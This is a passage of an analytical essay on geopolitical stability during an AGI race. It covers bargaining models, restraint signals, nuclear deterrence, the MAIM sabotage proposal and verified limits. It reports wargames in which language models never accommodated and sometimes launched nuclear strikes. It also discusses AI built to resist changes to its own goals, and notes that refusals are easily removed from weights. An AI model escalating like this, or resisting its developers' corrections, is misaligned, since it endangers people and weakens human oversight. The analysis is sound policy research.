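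Governments can also make an attack less likely to succeed. The RAND study recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. If this cut an attack's chance of success from 60% to 30%, the largest tolerable fall would grow from 5 to 8.3 points. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to put such resilience, along with defences against AI-enabled weapons, ahead of winning the race or slowing it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. However, scattered data centres are harder for rivals to count if the powers later want to limit them.

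### AI advisers in simulated crises

If leaders' beliefs matter this much, the advice they get from AI will matter too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might be less prone than people to emotion and misjudgment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave in simulated nuclear crises. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one ahead in technology and the other stronger in conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

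On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers to show which were more extreme. The players moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

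No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they said they would. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne found no sign that a taboo against nuclear weapons held the models back.

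Deadlines changed the results dramatically.

| Model | Games won against other models | Win rate without a deadline | Win rate with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | not given separately | not given separately |

These percentages come from very few games (75% is six wins out of eight), but the change in one AI model's behavior is worrying. The model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant certain defeat. A declining state in Fearon's model is in a similar position because it must act before a deadline or accept a worse outcome.

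The refusal to accommodate also matters for the bargaining theory, because peace in the examples above often depends on the rising state handing over most of the prize in the first year. An adviser that never recommends a large concession would miss that deal even when both countries preferred it to war.

Payne's experiment is weaker evidence about how AI would advise real leaders. The models played the game themselves rather than advising a human president, and the game always produced a winner, which may have encouraged them to compete. Developers had also released much stronger models by the end of 2026. But other experiments have had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers also depended heavily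 on how the researchers framed the scenario, so a leader who wanted an argument for attacking might get one by rewording the question.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A rising state has an interest in convincing its rivals that it won't exploit its new strength. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this if it expected to gain powerful AI well before other countries. They define "trampling" as using AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as choosing not to do that even when it would be easy. A promise of restraint would be fairly modest, since the United States could still compete and grow richer. They argue that it would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

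Rivals would have two reasons to doubt a state's promise of restraint. The *power-shift problem* is that evidence of the state's behavior today may not apply once AI has made it far stronger, and penalties that look large today may become trivial. The *type-shift problem* is that the state's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. If an aggressive government had a 5% chance of coming to power each year, the chance of this happening at least once would be 19% over four years and 64% over twenty.

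Costly signals are actions burdensome enough to show that a promise is sincere, or to make breaking it unattractive. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
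| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets in escrow | Only if the refund exceeds the gain |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from sending the same signal. Let W be what a state gains by avoiding a preventive war, and G the extra that an aggressive state would gain by later dominating its rivals. A restrained state will accept a cost of up to W for a signal that prevents the war, but an aggressive state will accept up to W + G, so it would send any signal that a restrained state would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

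A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, because it deters whenever it exceeds G. Reputation probably can't provide that penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, and a state with overwhelming power would have little to fear from other countries' disapproval.

Escrow would instead create a material penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. The United States would put assets beyond its own control, forfeit them if it broke its promise to a rival, and recover them otherwise. Making the fund large enough would be difficult, because assets worth a tenth of a country's yearly output would be worth only a hundredth of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. The fund would also need a neutral holder and assets that a dominant United States couldn't seize.

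Patell and Guest treat escrow, active shields and automatic degradation as speculative. An active shield usually means a defensive system that responds to attacks automatically. A rival with a reliable one would have less need to trust anyone's promise, but it might also feel safer attacking. Automatic degradation is another way to impose a reducible cost. For example, a country might build a valuable asset that decays unless the country keeps its word. Some of these ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, so they would help little if the power shift came soon.

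The paper argues that promises of restraint are more likely to work when rivals are uncertain. A rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it for trampling. Suppose the rival gives these probabilities of 30%, 50% and 40%. It would then put its chance of being trampled at 6%. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 20%, its estimate would fall to 3%, which might be enough to prevent an attack even if the rival still didn't fully believe the promise.

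Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures for this purpose. Regular diplomacy gives rivals repeated chances to check whether American aims have changed, and it lets Washington learn whether they are considering an attack, though it consists mostly of assurances that a country could give without meaning them. Rules about who controls the AI and how officials may use it could make a sudden change of policy harder. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

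A rival that expects the American lead to be temporary needs a promise that lasts only until the lead ends. In the earlier example, a state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%. If it returns to 60% after some years, the rising state must still guarantee its rival a minimum share while the lead lasts, even if it hands over everything in dispute this year.

| Length of the lead | Guaranteed yearly share needed to prevent an attack now |
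|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 3 years | 37% |
| 10 years | 47% |
| Permanent | 50% |

A promise that covers a short period can therefore be smaller and easier to believe. The four-year and twenty-year figures for a change of government show the same advantage.

But a temporary lead also gives the leader a motive for preventive attack, because it becomes the declining state when its chance of winning is about to fall from 60% back to 40%. Its promise of restraint must hold in the last year of the lead, when breaking it is most attractive. A lead that faded over several years would be safer than one that ended on the day a rival released a comparable system.

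### Commitments built into AI systems

A state could go further and make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that can't design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that can do these things but refuses even when its operator orders it to. The second approach would depart from the assumption that AI powers' systems do whatever their controllers want, because the AI would permanently refuse one set of orders.

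A weaker version would be feasible sooner. Developers already publish specifications of how they want their models to behave, and could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would signal restraint but not guarantee it, since training doesn't always produce the specified behavior and a government could have the rule removed. Patell and Guest also discuss devices inside AI chips that would prevent developers from giving a system certain abilities. The engineers who propose such devices think development might take several years.

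Game theory gives a reason to take commitments between AI systems seriously. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither has a reason to switch, because any other program would be betrayed and could do no better than mutual betrayal. People can't inspect each other's decisions in advance, so they face the usual dilemma.

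Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, which they think might aid both cooperation and coercion. In the earlier example, war broke out only because the rising state couldn't bind itself to a 56:44 split. If each state gave lasting control of the division to a program the other could inspect, the reason for war would disappear.

A real government would have to prove that the program its rival inspected was the one in charge, and that it would stay in charge after the balance of power changed. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can do this yet. A rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and rule out secret ones, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing hardware. A single inspection would not be enough, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse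 certain requests.

Restricting the AI might also leave other routes to the same advantage. A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that human engineers turned into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the restriction, unless it insisted on passing the restriction on to every later generation. To do that, it would have to resist changes to its own goals, which would make it harder for its developers to correct mistakes. The same method could lock in a malicious principle as firmly as a promise of restraint.

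## Deterrence by nuclear weapons and by threats of sabotage

Until AI powers can make promises that their rivals believe, peace will have to depend largely on threats. The oldest of these is nuclear retaliation, since a country that tries to conquer a nuclear power risks losing its own cities. A 2025 proposal would add the threat of sabotaging any AI project that seems likely to give its owner control over everyone else.

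### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

James Fearon, whose theory explains why declining states attack, doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. His chapter in the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In his view, it would remain so even if an AI boom made China or the United States ten times richer.

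To escape this threat, an AI power would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defense against them. A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried weapons stores at about the same time. The invented figures below show how good the attacker would need to be.

| Hidden launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that none survives |
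|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker faces a one-in-ten risk that at least one launcher survives. The calculation also assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but a single mistake by the attacker about how submarines sound could let a whole fleet survive.

Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could not know the numbers in the middle column. The attack depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and no one can rehearse it. AI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on assumptions that only the real attack would test.

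The defender can also make the problem harder. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the choice, because the information does not exist until the coin lands. Decoys give the attacker more targets to sort through. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining data from many sensors to pick out the real weapons may be beyond any computer. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

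A cyberattack on the defender's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Defenders can also protect these systems by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and giving crews random codes printed on paper.

Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely than a perfect attack. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could also deliver bombs without missiles, by smuggling small ones into its enemy's cities or sending them into harbors on underwater drones. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among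 the country's most pressing problems.

A country that has nuclear weapons but no AGI can use much of this deterrence. But this deterrence protects only what the country cares about most. An AI power might still seize less important territory, or territory belonging to a country without nuclear weapons. A company has no deterrent of its own and must rely on its home government's.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about Taiwan or Kashmir may win even if it is weaker. Nuclear deterrence can therefore make the settling period much safer without ending it, because rivals could still gain by racing and by pressing one another in lesser disputes.

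### How quickly a deterrent could fail

Fearon's argument works best if defenders have time to respond. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which they might not. The United States plans to use twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles for decades. If AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The last submarine would not yet have begun its first deployment, and sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. On these figures, sensing would reach that level by about 2035.

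This is a thought experiment, and even a century of research might not produce a sensor that finds a quiet submarine in a large ocean. Even with a working design, a navy would have to build the sensors, place them and learn to use them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

The disagreement is largely about whether repairs can keep up with breakthroughs. Suppose a new way to find hidden weapons appears, on average, ten years after the defender has dealt with the last one, and each repair takes two years. The deterrent is in doubt for two years out of every twelve, or 17% of the time. If breakthroughs come ten times as fast but repairs still take two years, it is in doubt for two years out of every three. If both speed up tenfold, the figure returns to 17%. A government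 can send bombers into the air within hours but needs many years to design and build a new class of submarine, so countries that rely on one kind of weapon are more exposed.

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more effective, and that states would respond with an expensive and possibly dangerous arms race. He still thinks a planned attack is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

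In such a crisis, even a partial improvement in a country's ability to destroy enemy weapons can make a first strike more likely. Suppose that a leader expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first, 80 if he strikes first and suffers retaliation, and nothing if nobody strikes. Striking first is the better choice only if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 80%. If AI lets him destroy more of the enemy's weapons, so that he loses only 30 from retaliation, striking first is the better choice whenever he thinks that chance is above 30%. The enemy can work this out and has more reason to fear him, so it becomes more likely to strike.

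A leader who acts on his estimate of 30 can start a war even if the estimate is wrong. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. The collection's editors add that even if a disarming strike were technically infeasible, one government's fear that another was about to acquire the means for it could lead to a preventive attack. Beliefs about a first-mover advantage also influenced the players in RAND's exercises. Predd and colleagues report that in one exercise, in which China reached AGI before any American company, the players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last.

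Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments know little about one another's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, but a government that believes it is in a race for survival has strong reasons to keep secrets.

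### The proposal to threaten sabotage

If fear of a rival's AI might cause an attack anyway, governments could try to turn that fear into a set of rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced this idea as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

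If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The top steps of this "escalation ladder" include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the state another chance to stop. Oscar Delaney of IAPS lists further possibilities, including hiring local criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent.

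The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", the term Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* for AI systems carrying out AI research without people. They think this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Rivals would at first rely on spies to detect a recursion, and would later use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted visits to data centres.

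MAIM also relies on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a determined state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to preserve some of this vulnerability by not hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

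Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, assuming that the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold. Giving each premise 80% would raise the result to 51%, and giving each 50% would lower it to about 13%.

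The proposal loses some support if AI powers can all control their systems. Hendrycks and Khoja say states might sabotage a rival because it might win or because it might lose control of its AI. The leader's allies would also fear a loss of control and might tolerate an attack that prevented it. If everyone trusts the leader's AI to obey, the only remaining fear is that the leader will win, which its allies may welcome.

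### Whether rivals could agree on what triggers an attack

A nuclear launch is a single event that a rival can see. Wildeford and Delaney, two IAPS researchers, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development offers nothing as clear. A government could make many small advances, none of which seemed to justify an attack, until it had reached the capability its rivals meant to prevent. It might also hide computing hardware underground or split a training run across many sites.

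Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how devastating such an attack would have to be. Governments could clarify the limits through regular talks, and an early act of sabotage would also show a rival that it had gone too far.

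The comparison with nuclear deterrence is only partly convincing. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would lead to nuclear retaliation, but everyone would notice if the American power grid failed. But a laboratory might automate its research one task at a time, and its rivals might not notice. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) centers on this objection, arguing that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

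*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the plan for better observation is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To break the circle, they might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail.

Even a clear trigger is useless if it comes too late. Some critics think a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If a government needs three months to detect a recursion, two to decide and one to act, it has 18 months to spare when the recursion takes two years and none when it takes six months. The leader's AI might also become strong enough to block sabotage before reaching superintelligence, which would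 leave less time to act.

MIRI would therefore move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to observe, but such a rule would prevent many harmless and valuable uses of AI. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Brundage proposes tying threats to agreed standards of safety and security. A coalition would use force only against a state that had broken known rules and created a clear and imminent danger.

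### Whether sabotage would stop a rival

A saboteur who sees the danger in time might still achieve little. MIRI points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. A similar weapon would have to spread through many kinds of hardware at many sites, and the owner could stop it by turning off the power.

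Physical attacks face a similar problem of scale. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised several early objections, which Mazarr has since restated. He believes neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure that so many strikes would be necessary, because computing is still highly concentrated.

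Rehman and colleagues also questioned why the threat of sabotage would deter a state, since it would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged. The rule for deterring cheats weighs the gain from success against the loss from failure. By that rule, if the state would lose only an investment worth a tenth of what it hopes to win, sabotage must have more than a 91% chance of success to deter it. Punishing the state in other ways would increase its loss but make a wider war more likely.

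Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its project instead of advancing it. Other states could also infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate, and would have grounds for stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a government expecting these consequences would continue regardless.

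War games suggest a less decisive outcome. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed progress but did not stop it. The MIRI writer had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. The games are weak evidence because they reflect what their designers and players believe about sabotage, but the results are consistent with the technical reasons for expecting delay.

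### Whether sabotage would lead to war

An attack on a data centre could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might guess this and ignore China's threats.

The more serious danger may be an attack based on a mistake. If each government were ready to strike as soon as the other came too close to superintelligence, but neither could tell how close the other was, both would grow more suspicious as they studied ambiguous evidence. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

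Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right that governments were capable of sabotage before anyone named the idea. An agreed series of small steps could well be safer than a sudden large attack by a government that had never discussed its limits. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

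But the advice not to harden AI projects does add to the danger. Hardening discourages attacks by making them less likely to succeed, as in Fearon's model. MAIM's supporters would give up some of that protection to keep the threat of sabotage believable. That might be worthwhile if it deters the race, but if the race continues, the projects will be easier to attack and governments will have more reason to attack them.

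### How long MAIM could last

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for "some years", until governments can move to a system with reliable inspections. MAIM would therefore lengthen the settling period by design. If sabotage halved the pace of AI on both sides, changes that would have taken two years would take four. Diplomats would gain two years, and governments would have longer to adapt to each change, but the powers would spend two more years watching one another for signs of a breakout.

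More AI powers would make this much harder. Suppose each power has a 1% chance per year of mistakenly attacking any given rival's AI project. With two powers, either could attack the other, which gives two attacker-target pairs and an 18% chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years. With five powers there are twenty pairs, so the chance reaches 18% in a single year. Many of these attacks would be small, so the chance of catastrophe is lower, but each attack would test whether the escalation ladder worked.

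Cheaper AI would weaken MAIM too. Suppose a forbidden project needs N chips today, rivals cannot reliably find a site with fewer than M, and better methods divide the number of chips needed by r each year. The project will fit into a hidden site after

T = ln(N/M)/ln r

years. The table assumes that the project needs a million chips today. All the numbers are invented.

| Largest site that can stay hidden | Chips needed fall each year by a factor of | Years until the project can hide |
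|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 2 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 chips | 3 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 chips | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 chips | 3 | 6.3 |

Dividing the project among several sites would shorten these times, and better monitoring of chips would lengthen them, as the last row shows. A small hidden project poses little threat while large projects are racing openly, because they will stay ahead of it. It would become dangerous once MAIM had stopped the large projects, so MAIM would be hardest to enforce after it had begun to work.

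One defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might agree to keep their computing in large, visible centres so that each remained vulnerable. The commenter also counted stealing a rival's model as a form of MAIM, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything. Theft might be the least dangerous kind of sabotage, but it would speed up diffusion and could increase the number of AI powers that have to watch one another.

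Delaney concludes that whether such a standoff could last for years or decades depends mainly on verification. Without it, each side has a reason to break out first.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Two RAND proposals from 2026 would protect AI projects from attack. One is Michael Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", which he explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The other is Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy.

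| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are AI projects left open to sabotage? | Largely | No | No |
| What must rivals do? | Give way to threats | Ideally, make matching pledges | Nothing |
| Does it limit AI progress? | Yes, if it works | No | No |

Mazarr thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch one. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would add better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and measures to protect society, from scattering and duplicating data centres to training people to cope when essential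 systems fail.

The goal of investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind is less provocative than it may sound, because two countries can both achieve it, whereas they cannot both win a race.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, at different times in different fields. No single step would then let one country dominate the others, and a country that fell behind in one area would have time to react. He expects the main dangers to come from accidents and from small groups using AI to design a disease or attack infrastructure. China and the United States would both want to prevent these, and he suggests they begin by cooperating against biological terrorism. Fearon also expects small groups to be the larger danger.

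Gradual change does not guarantee a stable balance, however. Many of the runaway leads in Sytsma's simulations took about a decade to become overwhelming, which would look gradual to the people living through it but could still leave the follower too far behind to catch up. Mazarr concedes that governments might behave differently if they came to expect a sudden threshold that could bring strategic defeat. His plan could see the AI powers through to stable coexistence if he is right about the pace, because neither an attack nor a small lead would gain them much. If he is wrong, the plan makes a surprise attack harder but does little about the growing lead that gives a rival a reason to attack.

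The Rideout strategy makes fewer assumptions. It does not require the United States to recognize when a rival is about to reach AGI, or to persuade that rival to sign an agreement. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to be able to survive the transition to AGI however it unfolds, and to keep as many options as possible afterward. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop countermeasures to new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared.

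*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review on the blog No News Is Not Good News, describes two new government bodies in the RAND plan, one to gather intelligence on foreign AI and one to organize quick responses. The reviewer doubts that new bureaucracies would make the government faster, and points out that scattered, duplicated facilities cost money and use computing less efficiently. China might also see the whole effort as preparation for a bid for dominance. That risk is real, since a country that has protected itself against attack may feel freer to attack others.

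Mueller's own chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection describes another difficulty, which is that making an attack less likely to succeed deters well only if attacking is expensive. An invasion is always expensive, but a cyberattack may cost so little that a state will try it even with a very low chance of success. If success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 1, any chance above 1% makes the attempt worthwhile, unless the attacker fears punishment, and the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry may not help either, because a state that is losing the race would gladly give up its own weak industry to cripple a rival's strong one.

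Resilience would still limit the damage from such attacks. Spreading computing beyond a few large centres would make MAIM harder, but it would also make the industry easier to keep running after an attack. More owners would mean more potential attackers, though a well-protected power grid resists all of them, identified or not.

The measures in the Rideout strategy would make the settling period safer but, by themselves, would do little to shorten it. They could keep working as long as countermeasures kept pace with new weapons. No News Is Not Good News raises the worry that a rival whose AI was rapidly improving itself might produce weapons faster than anyone could counter them. In that case, the strategy might only postpone defeat. A country that also had a secure nuclear deterrent would be harder to defeat, but it would have to keep that deterrent effective against the rival's new inventions.

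## Verified limits on AI and the US–China talks

Stronger defenses would help AI powers survive a race, but the race would continue. To stop it, the powers would have to agree on a limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. Some methods of gathering that evidence already work, while others exist only as designs. In 2026 the United States and China opened a new dialogue on the risks of AI, but they set no limit on how capable AI may become.

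### When a limit is worth keeping

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. Accelerating means spending less effort on reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country on the normal path is first with probability x, which is less than one half. Whenever either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger of war, misuse or loss of control.

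Suppose the rival holds back. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x, so it pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what a country can expect when the cost is below or above 16.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff if c = 10 | Expected payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
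| Accelerates | Holds back | 66 | 51 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |

At a cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. At a cost of 25, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because that gets it 35 instead of 19. The two could therefore end up in a race that neither wants, just because each fears the other will accelerate.

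Verification can help in both cases. The RAND paper treats x, the careful country's chance of being first, as fixed, but a careful country that detected acceleration early could raise x by speeding up in response. In the example with a cost of 10, the dilemma disappears once x is above 0.375.

In the example where the cost c is 25, each country's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Holding back is better if that probability is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 64% here. If early detection raised x to 0.45, the threshold would fall to 16%.

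The cost c includes the fear of losing control of AI, which AI powers would no longer have if their systems obeyed them. If losing that fear reduced c from 25 to 10, the countries would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Solving alignment could therefore make a limit harder to keep, and it would remove one of the main reasons for wanting a limit.

The timing of the prize matters as well. In a longer version of the game, each country picks a path and follows it until AGI arrives, collecting smaller benefits from ordinary AI along the way. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given year. C is the yearly benefit when both countries hold back, and F is what a country gets by accelerating alone. Holding back is stable if

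((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With a cost of 10, the bracket equals 6. If holding back is worth 1 more per year than accelerating alone, the limit is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving each year is below about 14%. AI powers would already have AGI, so they would be competing for the next large step, such as superintelligence. They would find a limit easiest to keep while that step still looked distant.

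### How quickly someone must catch a cheat

Once two rivals have signed a limit, each has to decide whether to break it in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Winning a race is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the country that cheats first wins with probability q. Losing counts as zero, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side wants to cheat if

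W(1 − d)q < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider W = 1.5 and d = 10% reasonable. With those values, a country gains from cheating only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe (d) | Cheating pays if the cheat's chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
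| 3 | 10% | 37% |

A cheat whom the other side catches at once has roughly an even chance of winning the race that follows. Fast detection therefore protects the agreement in every row but the last, where a government would rather have a fair race than the agreement. No chance of winning makes cheating worthwhile once d is above 1 − 1/W, which is a third when W is 1.5. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/W, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/W.)

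Suppose a cheater's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by two percentage points with each month of undetected cheating. In the first row, the other side has 12 months to discover the cheating before it becomes worthwhile. In the third row, it has less than three months. If AI progressed ten times faster, so that each month added 20 points, the 12 months would shrink to about five weeks.

By the same calculation, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse an equal agreement. With the first row's values, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, to that leader, slightly more than the agreement. Its rival could still persuade it to sign by offering concessions worth another 8%.

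Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose to a rival than see everyone die has less to fear from a race, so it has more reason to cheat than in the model.

### Racing toward an expected loss

A race can continue even when everyone in it expects to be worse off. Tan (2026) calls these conditions the "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI wins the prize, but both countries suffer equally if the deployment goes wrong.

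Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 200. The country that deploys first gets the prize only if there is no catastrophe, so it can expect 60 − 80 − 10, or −30. The other can expect −80. Each country therefore prefers deploying first to letting the other do so, although both would be better off, at zero, if neither deployed. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, the figures become −110 and −160, and going first is still better by 50 because the catastrophe hits both countries equally whichever one deploys.

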